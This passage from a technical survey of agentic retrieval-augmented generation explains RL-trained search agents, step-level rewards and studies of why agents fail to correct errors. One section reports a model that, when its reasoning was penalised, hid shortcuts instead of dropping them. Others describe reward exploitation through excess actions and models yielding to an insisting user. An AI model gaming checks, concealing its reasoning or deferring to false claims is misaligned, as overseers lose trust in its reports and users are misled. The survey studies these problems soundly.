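When the smaller agent had to search all of Wikipedia, its exact match on HotpotQA fell to 10.9%. Even with gold claims, HALT stopped the search on only 6.4% of questions. This saved very little time, but the agent answered 39.1% of those questions correctly. A designer could use HALT's stopping signal to decide whether to trust an answer or abstain. Roh and Han tested only agents with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and a frontier model might make both stopping errors less often or in different places.

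### Dividing the work among agents

Separate agents, each with its own prompt and memory, can also handle the planning, searching and answering. Tang and colleagues describe two such designs. MA-RAG has separate agents for planning, defining each step, extracting evidence and writing the answer. JADE has several specialised roles under a central planner.

In the *Armada* example, a planner might write two tasks, "Find the author of *Armada*" and "Find which of the author's other novels Spielberg was going to film". A search agent would carry them out and pass short extracts to an answering agent. Each agent would have a narrower job and a shorter prompt, and the search agent could discard the useless film pages before they reached the others.

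The division creates new ways to fail. If the planner shortens the second task to "List the author's other novels", the search agent may return a correct list that doesn't mention Spielberg, and the answering agent has to guess. A single controller would still have the original question in memory. A planner can also write tasks that the search agent can't carry out. Mishra and colleagues explain that JADE addresses this by training the planner and the other roles together as one policy, so the planner learns what the others can do.

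The agents also have to exchange messages, and two of them may retrieve the same evidence. If every agent talks to every other, $n$ agents have $n(n-1)/2$ links, which is 6 for four agents and 28 for eight. Making one agent a central planner reduces the links to $n-1$, but the others then depend on its instructions. Tang and colleagues conclude that several agents are worth having only if the gains from specialisation outweigh these drawbacks.

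Stopping is harder too, because no single memory holds the whole state of the work. Mishra and colleagues list agreement among the agents as the usual stopping condition, but warn that agents can debate endlessly or agree on a false premise. Agreement among copies of one model is especially weak evidence, since they probably make the same mistakes.

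## Learning when to search by reinforcement learning

If a language model chooses its own next action, its policy can come from a prompt or from training. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) used only a prompt in *Search-o1*. They noticed that one of their reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times in an average response to difficult science questions, and they took such words as signs of missing knowledge.

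The Search-o1 prompt lets the model write a search query at any point in its reasoning. In one example, the model searches for the structure of trans-cinnamaldehyde while counting the carbon atoms in the product of three chemical reactions. After each query, the software pauses the model and runs the search. In a separate step, the same model reads the documents, the query and the reasoning so far, and condenses the useful parts into a short passage. Only that passage goes back into the main reasoning, because long documents might disrupt it. However, if the condensing step drops or distorts a detail, the main reasoning can't recover it without another search.

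A prompt lets the model search but doesn't teach it to use search well. Supervised training, as in Self-RAG, needs good examples to imitate, and *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) points out that these are hard to produce in large numbers. Reinforcement learning can work with only questions and their known answers. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the more successful ones more likely.

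### How Search-R1 works

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to decide when to search. The prompt tells the model to reason first, search if it lacks knowledge, reason again about the results, and answer when it needs nothing more. The prompt specifies only this format, with no advice on how to reason or when to double-check.

In one of the published runs, the model has to name the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born.

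1. **Think.** The model writes that it needs to find out about the singer behind the fragrance.
2. **Search.** It writes the query "Curious fragrance information".
3. **Read.** The system adds the retrieved passages to the text. They name Britney Spears.
4. **Repeat.** The model searches for "Britney Spears birthplace" and reads that Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi. It then searches for "McComb, Mississippi location".
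5. **Answer.** It answers "McComb, Mississippi".

A model with the same kind of training but no search tool assumed the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". A Search-R1 run can take at most four actions, and this one used all four.

The reward $r(x, y)$ for a run $y$ on question $x$ is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

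$$J(\theta) = \bar{r} - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward over the training questions, in runs where the model $\pi_\theta$ can use the search engine. The second term is a KL penalty like the one in Reflective RAG. Here it penalizes drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model that training started with, which discourages the model from losing its general language ability as it learns to increase the reward. The weight $\beta$ is only 0.001, so the model can still change a lot.

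The main training algorithm, PPO, adjusts the probability of each token in a run. It maximises

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_t I(y_t) \min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right).$$

The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the run turned out than expected, and $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ removes the incentive to change that ratio by more than 20% in one update.

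The factor $I(y_t)$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for retrieved text, so retrieved text doesn't count towards the loss. Without this mask, a successful run would train the model to write the Wikipedia text it retrieved, and a failed run would train it not to, although neither has much to do with searching well. Each search can add up to 500 tokens of passages, so this could be a large part of the training signal. When Jin and colleagues removed the mask, the 7B model's average score fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

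### Search-R1's results

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They tested the models on those two datasets and five others, and each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows average exact match, in per cent. "Base" models have had only pre-training, while "instruct" models have also learned to follow instructions.

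| System | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 27.0 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
| Search-o1's prompt | 25.5 | 20.6 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without search, base | 22.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
| Search-R1, instruct | 32.5 | 38.5 | 43.3 |
| Search-R1, base | 30.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

The paper's headline improvements of 41% with the 7B model and 20% with the 3B model are relative gains over plain RAG, equal to 12.7 and 5.5 points. Search-o1's prompt did worse than plain RAG on the two smaller models, but Li and colleagues had designed it for much stronger reasoning models.

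Some of Search-R1's gain probably comes from learning to read passages and give short answers that match the reference exactly. The baselines don't include a plain RAG system trained with the same reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better decisions about searching.

The results also depend on the training algorithm. PPO estimates the expected reward with a second model, whereas GRPO uses the average reward of several runs on the same question. Jin and colleagues prefer PPO because GRPO's rewards sometimes collapsed late in training. GRPO had the higher final score in three of the four comparisons on the 3B and 7B models. PPO scored higher only on the 7B base model, by 43.1% to 35.0%, and the headline result comes from that comparison.

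### Two right answers, one reward

Suppose a model answers the question about the author of *Armada* twice. The first time, it searches for "Armada novel" and then "Ernest Cline", and answers "*Ready Player One*". The second time, it makes the same two searches and three more, for reviews of *Armada*, the plot of *Armada* and reviews of *Ready Player One*, and gives the same answer. Both runs get a reward of 1, even though the three extra searches weren't needed.

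With GRPO, the advantage of a run is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If these two runs are right and three others are wrong, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Both right runs then have an advantage of

$$\frac{1 - 0.4}{0.49} \approx 1.22,$$

and training makes every query in them more likely, including the useless ones. A wrong run gets −0.82 throughout, even if it found the article on Cline and only misread it. If all five runs are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Deciding which steps deserve the reward is called credit assignment.

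### Rewarding each step

*HiPRAG* splits a run into steps, each with or without a search. One judge flags needless searches, and another flags steps without a search that contain errors. If $A$ is 1 for a right answer, $F$ is 1 for the correct format, and $N_{\text{good}}$ of the run's $N$ steps pass, the reward is

$$R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4\,A F\, \frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N}.$$

The short run gets 1.4. If the model could have answered the three extra queries from memory, the long run gets $1 + 0.4 \times 2/5 = 1.16$. The model earns the bonus only if its answer is right. The test for needless searches gives the model each query without the passages from earlier steps, so it would count a second search for an obscure fact as necessary even if the first search had already found that fact.

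The experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct show which half of the bonus matters. They measure accuracy as the share of answers that contain the reference answer, which is more lenient than exact match.

| Bonus for avoiding | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Needless searches only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Missing searches only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
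| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Almost all the gain in accuracy came from discouraging the model from skipping necessary searches. Discouraging only needless searches made it slightly less accurate, because it answered from memory when it should have searched. When training discouraged both, a 3B model averaged 1.75 searches per question, compared with 2.45 for Search-R1.

The best 7B version reached 67.2%, compared with 61.2% for the same model without the bonus and 62.5% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The paper also reports that over-search fell from more than 27% to 2.3%, but the 27% figure comes from earlier work that used a different test. In the paper's own matched comparison, the rate fell from 5.2% to 2.3%.

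### Measuring what each search adds

HiPRAG needs outside judges. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, instead use the model's own probabilities, much as Reflective RAG does to correct its labels. Their method, IGPO, rewards each search by how much it raises the probability of the right answer $a$:

$$r_t = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q, o_{\leq t}) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q, o_{\leq t-1}).$$

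Here $q$ is the question, $o_{\leq t}$ is the run up to step $t$, and the log-probability is an average over the answer's tokens. IGPO then standardises these gains across the group of runs. A first search may only pay off later, so IGPO also gives each step part of the credit for the steps after it:

$$\tilde{R}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\, \tilde{r}_k.$$

The table shows this calculation for the two *Armada* runs, using invented probabilities, $\gamma = 0.8$ and treating the answer as a single token. The model starts with a 20% chance of answering correctly. The group contains only these two runs, and both answer correctly, so the reward for the final answer adds nothing.

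| Run | Search | Probability afterwards | Gain | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | *Armada* novel | 22% | 0.10 | +0.72 |
| Short | Ernest Cline | 90% | 1.41 | +1.58 |
| Long | *Armada* novel | 22% | 0.10 | −1.01 |
| Long | *Armada* reviews | 22% | 0 | −0.59 |
| Long | *Armada* plot | 22% | 0 | +0.13 |
| Long | Ernest Cline | 90% | 1.41 | +1.02 |
| Long | *Ready Player One* reviews | 90% | 0 | −0.69 |

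This pair would provide no training signal under GRPO, whereas IGPO favours the short run. IGPO still assigns credit imprecisely. The opening search gets opposite credit in the two runs even though it is identical, and the search for the plot of *Armada* gets a little credit because it came just before a useful search.

*A²TGPO* (2026) refines the method by comparing each search only with searches at the same position in other runs, so it no longer compares an opening search with the one that found the answer. In *TIPS*, Xie et al. compute a similar reward with a separate teacher model. They report that, with a 7B model, this reward improved exact match by 11.8% over PPO.

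IGPO needs the right answer during training, and it rewards whatever makes the model more likely to give that answer. A passage that mentions *Ready Player One* in an unrelated context could therefore earn credit without supporting the answer.

### Fewer steps and less text

In *TeaRAG*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to reduce the number of tokens a search agent uses. Their reward measures how well the run's queries, retrieved passages and summaries match each piece of gold evidence, adds up the best matches and divides by the number of steps. The short *Armada* run, with two pieces of evidence and perfect matches, would score 1.0. The long run would score 0.46 because it took five steps to find the same evidence.

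TeaRAG uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of runs and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. A run with a fully correct answer to a multi-hop question must have a score of at least 0.7 to be the better one, so the long run wouldn't qualify. Zhang and colleagues repeated the cycle of sampling and training three times. The table shows the average exact match for Llama3-8B on six datasets after each round.

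| Reward | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 42.9% | 37.1% | – |
| Right answer and format | 42.9% | 43.3% | 39.7% |
| Right answer, format and evidence per step | 43.0% | 43.6% | 45.1% |

When the reward depended only on the answer, training started to favour right answers from badly formatted runs, and accuracy collapsed in the second round. Adding a format reward delayed the collapse by one round. The average number of steps rose from 1.48 to 2.13 as accuracy fell. With the evidence reward, the average fell to 1.31.

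TeaRAG also shortens the retrieved text by replacing some passages with brief facts from a knowledge graph. Altogether, it used 61% fewer output tokens with Llama3-8B and 59% fewer with Qwen2.5-14B, counting retrieved text as output. The advertised accuracy gains of 4% and 2% are relative: the two models scored 45.1% and 47.4% on exact match, compared with 43.4% and 46.5% for Search-R1 models of similar size that used the same reranker. Removing the knowledge graph hardly changed accuracy (44.8% and 47.6%), but each search then returned about a quarter more text.

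### More actions and an editable memory

In Search-R1, everything the model writes or retrieves stays in its context, including its mistakes. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRag-R1*, let the model remove material. (They are not the Jiang and colleagues who developed FLARE.) Their memory is a stack, in which the newest item is always on top. The model has six actions:

- *Plan*, *think*, *search* and *conclude* each add an item.
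- *Backtrack* removes one or more items from the top after an error, so the model can try again from an earlier point.
- *Summarise* replaces recent items with a shorter version.

If the model searched for the wrong Ernest Cline, for example, it could delete those passages before they affected later steps.

A run earns its main reward for the final answer and a small extra reward for each correctly formatted action. A separate reward model also scores whether each search was relevant and whether each change to the memory helped. The total of these extra rewards is capped because a model could otherwise exploit them by taking as many actions as possible. If a run exceeds the cap, training scales all its extra rewards down proportionally. The cap limits the reward from useless searches but doesn't penalize them, since a correctly formatted search earns something whatever it finds.

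With a 3B model, AgenticRag-R1 averaged an F1 of 33.6 on seven datasets, compared with 30.2 for Search-R1. Removing the two memory actions, *backtrack* and *summarise*, lowered AgenticRag-R1's F1 to 27.4. Keeping all six actions but removing the rewards for relevant searches and useful memory changes lowered it to 19.9, far below Search-R1. Extra actions seem to hurt performance until the model learns in training how to use them.

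The paper also concludes that longer runs bring consistent gains. On 2WikiMultihopQA, F1 rose steadily, from 23.9 with a limit of 10 steps to 47.5 with 30. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-step questions, F1 was 10.0, 31.8, 14.3, 21.4 and 35.5 with limits of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 steps, which looks more like noise than a trend.

### Repairing a run during training

*Search-R2* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual actions but adds a second role. An actor writes a complete run of reasoning and searches, and a refiner then judges whether the run is coherent. If it isn't, the refiner finds the step where the run first went wrong, keeps everything before that step and has the actor rewrite the rest. In one example, a run was moving towards the wrong Philippine president, Aguinaldo, and the repair redirected it to Quezon. The actor and the refiner are the same model with different prompts,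 and training improves both at once.

The reward is

$$R = r_{\text{answer}} \times (1 + r_{\text{evidence}}),$$

where $r_{\text{evidence}}$ is the share of retrieved passages that a judge considers useful. As in HiPRAG, a wrong answer gets no credit for its searches.

He and colleagues show that the refiner helps only if it rejects the runs that a new ending would improve and cuts them in the right place. These conditions are much like those for revising a draft. With Qwen2.5-7B, average exact match on seven datasets rose from 35.0% for Search-R1 to 40.4%. Adding the refiner accounted for 3.9 points of the gain, the evidence reward for 0.7 and training both roles together for 0.8. Training took about 9% longer. Search-R1 still scored lower when trained on twice as many runs per question.

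The comparison uses the GRPO version of Search-R1. Jin and colleagues' PPO version scored 43.1%, higher than Search-R2, with the same base model, retriever and datasets. The PPO version trained for 500 steps rather than 300, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but choosing a different algorithm may have raised the score more than adding a refiner.

He and colleagues also drop the refiner when they deploy the model, so the refiner's main contribution is better examples for the actor to learn from. The deployed system checks its own runs only if the actor has learned to do so.

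### Does correction emerge by itself?

Jin and colleagues describe the third search in the Britney Spears example as self-verification. The model already had the answer and searched again, although its prompt didn't ask it to verify anything. But it searched for the location of "McComb, Mississippi", a query that already names the state. This didn't check where Spears was born, and could equally be a wasted search. Search-R1 also searched more often as training progressed, and more than a quarter of its searches were unnecessary in Wu and colleagues' tests.

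A further search counts as correction only if it responds to a problem and changes the result when the earlier answer was wrong. An example of a model searching again is not enough to show this. A better test would be to plant a misleading passage in a run and count how often the model recovers.

There is somewhat stronger evidence that building correction in helps. AgenticRag-R1's average F1 fell by 3.9 points when Jiang and colleagues removed only the *backtrack* action. In Reflective RAG, forcing another step after a bad label also raised accuracy, though a simple rule to search again every time did about as well. Correction could still emerge in larger models without being built in. Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, gained consistently from refining its answers.

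### New questions, search engines and collections

Search-R1 transfers well to new questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which it was not trained on, the 7B model scored 38.2%, compared with 23.5% for plain RAG. But Search-R1, HiPRAG and Search-R2 all trained and tested with the same retriever on the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so their results don't establish whether the models learned to search in general or only to search that collection with that tool.

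Zhang and colleagues tested a small tool change by adding a reranker to models trained without one. The 7B Search-R1 model improved from 41.3% to 43.4%, and the 14B model from 44.7% to 46.5%. R1-Searcher, a similar model, gained 0.7 points on average but lost 4.8 points on Bamboogle. These policies seem to tolerate improved search results more easily than SIM-RAG's critic, which lost half its accuracy in one test after the same kind of change.

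A reranker is an easy test, though, because the passages still come from Wikipedia and are usually more relevant than before. A company's files might use unfamiliar abbreviations, and the open web contains pages that contradict each other or are deliberately misleading. A model trained to search Wikipedia has had little need to judge whether a source is reliable. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) describes ZeroSearch, which trains a model with simulated retrieval. That model has to adapt as soon as it uses a real search engine.

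### Training against a check

Rewarding the steps as well as the answer gives the model more feedback to learn from, but the model can also learn to satisfy the checks on those steps without searching well. The failed attempt to reward Reflective RAG's labels is an example.

A check on the model's written reasoning carries a further risk, because the model can pass it by writing less. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty made the reasoning look better and the remaining shortcuts harder to detect. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

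HiPRAG's check for missing searches could have a similar effect, because its judge reads the reasoning in steps without a search. A model could avoid being flagged by searching for a doubtful fact, as intended, or by relying on the fact without writing it down. HiPRAG uses the same judges to measure its final error rates, so those rates can't show whether the model is searching more or just leaving doubtful facts out of its reasoning. A judge not used in training would be a better test, especially if it checked the searches and sources as well as the model's account of them.

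## Errors that survive the correction loop

A system can search again and check its draft but still return the wrong answer it started with. Suppose an employee asks a company's search assistant how long customers have to return a product. The assistant answers "60 days" from memory, but the policy in the company's files allows 30. The employee then asks it to check. The correction can fail at four points, and each needs a different fix.

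| Where the error survives | What happens | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The search never finds the source | No search returns the policy | Better queries or a better index |
| The agent never opens the source | The policy is in the results, but the assistant sees only its title and a short preview | Put the relevant passage into the prompt |
| The agent reads the source but keeps its old answer | The assistant reads "30 days" and repeats "60 days" | Give the passage more weight than the earlier answer |
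| The agent runs out of steps | The assistant reads "30 days", keeps searching until it reaches its limit and returns nothing | Stop the search sooner |

An accuracy score counts all four as failures, so a designer who has only that score may fix the wrong part.

### A collection with marked evidence

To separate these causes, a researcher needs to know which documents contain the answer. Nobody has such a list for the live web, where pages also change between one test and the next. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, therefore built a fixed collection for an existing set of hard web-search questions, BrowseComp. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who built RINSE.)

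OpenAI's o3 received each question with its answer and looked for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking those pages and looking for missing ones. This left 830 multi-hop questions with complete evidence. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and Google's results for those were added as distracting pages.

The collection has 100,195 documents. An average question has 6.1 evidence documents, which support some part of the reasoning. Of these, 2.9 are gold documents, which contain the final answer. Sometimes the answer is only implicit, as when a question asks how many publications someone wrote and the document lists them.

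Because the documents never change, every agent can search the same collection with the same retriever. An agent that fails without retrieving a gold document has a search problem, while one that retrieves a gold document and still fails has a problem at a later step. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of the questions correctly when it had to search with a good retriever, and 93.5% when it received all the marked documents. The model and the scores are now old, but most of its failures clearly came from not having the evidence.

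### The search never finds the source

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six open-weight agents on all 830 questions with one retriever. For five of them, 52% to 64% of failures were runs that never retrieved a gold document. The sixth, Kimi K2.6, had retrieved at least one gold document in 52% of its failures. Its accuracy was almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's (69.2% and 68.6%), so agents with similar scores can need different repairs. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHop*, found a similar contrast between two Claude models. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were within a point of each other in accuracy, but Opus retrieved more and Sonnet was better at combining what it had retrieved.

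On 366 questions, some of Liu and Zhu's agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. Those that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, while those that didn't were right 2.2% of the time, so the agents almost never answered these questions from memory. Finding the document may not explain the whole gap, because an agent that partly knows the answer can also write better queries.

Since all six agents used the same retriever, the differences in what they found came from their queries. The weakest agent, gpt-oss-120b, followed 5.0% of its queries with a nearly identical one, while the other agents did so at most 1.5% of the time. Liu and Zhu call this repetition the cleanest behavioural predictor of failure. But the link depends heavily on one agent and is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for general differences between the agents.

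Searches that look different but find nothing new are far more common than repeated queries, so a filter that blocks repeats would save little. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches added no new evidence, even counting the pages opened afterwards. Failed runs lasted 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. The agent has to notice that its current idea is wrong, which can be difficult when the idea seems to fit. One question described the US state of Idaho and asked for its state bird. GLM 5.1, the most accurate of the six agents, misread a clue about a neighbouring country and settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand. It explained away the remaining clues and answered with a Himalayan bird.

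A faulty first plan can also misdirect every later search. *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) combines single-step questions into 1,305 questions of two to four steps, and keeps the shorter versions so that researchers can find the step where a model fails. GPT-5 gave the exact answer to 48.4% of the two-step questions but only 22.6% of the 84 four-step ones.

You et al. attribute the vast majority of failures to bad plans. In their example, the question asks which team a football kicker faced when he made his sixth career game-winning kick. The model used the sixth game-winner to identify the player, although that clue belonged to the next step. It then planned to look for the first professional team he faced, which the question never mentions. The example is not entirely fair, because the question packs four steps into one tangled sentence that a person could also misread.

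On the four-step chains, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 failed in opposite ways. GPT-5 tended to take too many steps, averaging 8.3 when it failed and 4.5 when it succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop too early, averaging 2.8 steps when it failed and 4.2 when it succeeded.

Sending more queries at once, an obvious remedy, made retrieval worse in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026). Six models each turned the BrowseComp-Plus questions into sets of queries before seeing any results. On the 809 questions that allowed a full comparison, every model's queries found fewer gold documents than the original question did, by 6.9 to 12.8 points. When Qwen3.5 instead searched step by step, reading the results between searches, it found 50.4% of the gold documents, compared with 37.1% for the original question when both retrieved the same number of pages.

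### How often is search to blame?

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Liu and Zhu. It covers 1,243 failed runs from eight open-weight models on five benchmarks, and annotators marked the earliest decisive error in each. Only 22.8% of the failures came from not searching for the necessary evidence. The largest group, 27.2%, came from mishandling candidate answers, such as settling on one that fits only the most striking clues. In another 19.1%, the agent accepted a candidate that didn't meet a condition in the question.

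The two teams disagree partly because Liang and colleagues kept only failures that annotators could explain from the record of the run, which is harder when the crucial source never appears in it. They also classify the same run differently. If an agent settles on Uttarakhand and never searches for Idaho, Liu and Zhu count this as a missing source, while Liang and colleagues would probably count it as a mishandled candidate. The right answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of Liang and colleagues' failed runs. In many of the others, the agent may never have had the answer, even though its first mistake was one of judgement.

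### The agent never opens the source

Pagadala and colleagues tested what happens after a search succeeds. They recorded a wrong closed-book answer from each model, replayed it to the same model as an earlier turn in the conversation, worded as a best guess, and then let the model search. Each search returned the titles and 500-character previews of five pages, and the model had to open a page to read more.

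In the main search runs, on 100 questions, replaying a wrong answer made runs more likely to end with that answer. The share that did so rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia. Accuracy changed less, falling from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 and rising from 13% to 19% for Nemotron. These accuracy changes may be noise, because simply rerunning Qwen3.5 changed its accuracy by 4 points.

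The two models failed to correct the error at different steps. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that repeated the wrong answer had retrieved a gold document. Eight of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that repeated it had retrieved one, but only three had opened it.

Longer lists of results didn't solve this. With the wrong answer in the conversation, returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the recall of gold documents, the usual measure of a retriever, by 8.6 points. But the share of runs that opened a gold document fell by 1.0 point, and accuracy rose by 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0), so there is no sign that the longer lists helped the user.

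Pagadala and colleagues then controlled what the agents received, using 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. In one version, they put a gold document at the top of the first set of results. In two others, they put a passage straight into the prompt. The passage was decisive in one, meaning it settled the question, and neutral in the other. Each agent ran every version with and without the earlier wrong answer. The table gives the changes in accuracy in points, with 95% intervals.

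| Comparison | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Gold document listed first, against ordinary search | +22.0 (6.0 to 38.0) | +10.0 (−4.1 to 25.0) |
| Decisive passage in the prompt, against gold document listed first | +34.7 (16.3 to 53.2) | +18.0 (0.0 to 36.5) |
| Decisive passage in the prompt, against neutral passage | +51.0 (35.4 to 66.0) | +22.4 (7.7 to 40.0) |

The agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs, even with a gold document at the top of the list. A 500-character preview may be too short to show why a page matters.

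A working system can't copy the most successful version because it can't identify the decisive passage in advance, but it could show the agent more of each page. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 35.4% when it received only the first 512 tokens of each result, and 43.6% when it also had a tool for opening full documents.

### The agent reads the source but keeps its old answer

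To study this point separately, Pagadala and colleagues removed the search tool and supplied the passages themselves. This larger experiment added two open models, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, and covered 709 questions. Each model got only questions it had answered wrongly from memory. The passages contained the answer, contained only partial evidence, were merely on topic, or were left out. The model's earlier wrong answer was also left out in some conditions. In others, the model had stated it as a guess or with confidence ("The answer is…"), or a user insisted on it and asked the model to confirm it. Together, these variations made 26,665 test conditions.

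The table covers the conditions in which the passages contained the answer. Each model received the same passages in the same order, with and without the earlier answer.

| Model | Accuracy with no earlier answer | Change after its own confident answer | Change when a user insists | Repeats the wrong answer when a user insists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7% | 0.0 | −3.5 | 1.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 96.5% | −1.1 | −2.4 | 0.6% |
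| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | −2.0 | −12.6 | 4.7% |
| Nemotron | 73.2% | −16.1 | −32.9 | 49.1% |

Sticking to a confident earlier answer is mostly a problem for Nemotron. The other three models lost two points or less. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, Nemotron accepted it about half the time, even though the right answer was in its context.

The insisting user also caused gpt-oss-120b to lose 67 answers that it had got right without the pressure. It abstained in 34 of these cases and repeated the user's claim in only 19, so counting only repeated errors would miss most of the losses. Some of the abstentions may be replies to the request for confirmation, since a model asked to confirm a false claim may say only that it can't. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because the speaker, the wording and the request all changed together.

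An earlier wrong answer does more harm when the passages don't contain the right one. Gemma 4 abstained in 383 cases where it had only on-topic passages that lacked the answer. When the conversation also contained its own confident wrong answer, it repeated that answer in 160 of those cases, although the evidence was no stronger.

Telling models to be careful didn't reliably help. In a smaller study of nine questions, Pagadala and colleagues instructed models to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis and check it against the evidence first. With this instruction, Nemotron's right answers fell from 31 to 29 out of 72, its abstentions rose from 2 to 13, and its other wrong answers fell from 27 to 15. Half of the 72 responses had no decisive passage to draw on. Qwen3.5 gave 33 right answers with or without the instruction.

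Removing the old answer from the prompt looks more promising, much as Chain-of-Verification hides the draft from the checker. The conditions with no earlier answer in effect test this approach, and Nemotron's losses of 16.1 and 32.9 points show how much that model could gain from it. But the software would have to identify which parts of the conversation to hide, and a user's follow-up question may not make sense without them.

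Clear evidence can also be enough to keep a model from repeating an error. In the nine-question study, five models gave 180 responses to prompts that included a decisive passage, and none of the responses repeated the earlier wrong answer. That answer was always worded as a hedged guess, which is easier to abandon than a confident claim.

These results come from four open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, and frontier models might behave differently. Pagadala and colleagues took one response per condition and relied mainly on a model to judge it. Plain text matching gave similar losses when the user insisted, 30.8 points for Nemotron and 11.0 for gpt-oss-120b.

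### The agent runs out of steps

Nemotron also kept searching until it reached its 20-step limit in 19 of the 51 completed search runs that began with a decisive passage in the prompt. The software then withdrew the search tool and prompted it for a final answer, but Nemotron returned no text. Of the 26 answers it gave in the required format, 21 were correct.

Nemotron answered 89% of the same questions correctly from the same passages when it had no search tool, but was right in only about 40% of runs when it had one. Simply having the option to search seems to have prevented many correct answers. Qwen3.5 was right 44 times in 50 with the tool, so the problem doesn't affect every model.

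The setup may have contributed. Pagadala and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning for these runs and capped each step at 4,096 tokens. The scorer also rejected answers in bold type, though accepting them would have added only four right answers to Nemotron's 21. A request for a final answer at step 20 clearly came too late. The stopping rules described earlier might have ended the search sooner, but this experiment didn't use them.

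### Too much text in the prompt

An agent can also run out of room in its context, the text that the model reads at each step. In Liu and Zhu's runs, short extracts from search results filled 66% to 85% of the context, while the pages the agents opened took up 2% to 16%. Tongyi DeepResearch, one of the six agents, ended 38.0% of its runs without an answer, nearly always because its context overflowed.

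Liu and Zhu write that these runs had often already found a gold document, though their figures imply that about 39% had. The other 61% ran out of room before finding one, so more room would have helped them only if their queries had also improved.

There is less evidence that agents overlook a passage because other text surrounds it. After an agent had found its first gold document, 58% to 74% of its later searches added nothing new, so the useful passage was soon a small part of a long prompt. But across the six agents, context length had almost no relation to accuracy. Liang and colleagues found that agents that searched more had a smaller share of failures from missing evidence and a larger share from mishandled candidates and conditions. They take this as a sign that long contexts are hard to manage. The pattern could also arise because the shares of all the causes add up to 100%, so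 when one falls, others must rise.

*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests a remedy for crowded contexts. The system searches passages of up to 1,024 tokens, because longer passages are easier to match with a query, but gives the agent only the best-matching tenth or so of each. If a later search returns the same extract, the software replaces it with a short reference. The agent can ask for more of the surrounding text. With three models on three benchmarks, including BrowseComp-Plus, CORE had higher accuracy and found more of the evidence than two other open-source systems in all nine comparisons. CORE also changes which text the agent receives, so these gains can't be attributed to a shorter context alone.

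A cruder policy is to delete old material. In the BrowseComp tests reported in *Jais 3* (2026), the software removes all earlier searches and their results once the context reaches 95,000 tokens, and the model continues without them. This prevents an overflow but can delete the passage needed to answer the question.

### False pages that pass every check

Suppose the company's files also contain last year's policy, which did allow 60 days, and the assistant's search returns that policy first. A relevance grader accepts it because it is about returns, and a sufficiency grader accepts it because it answers the question completely. The answer checker then compares "60 days" with the page and finds full support, so faithfulness is 100%. The page also agrees with the assistant's first answer, and the loop stops after one round.

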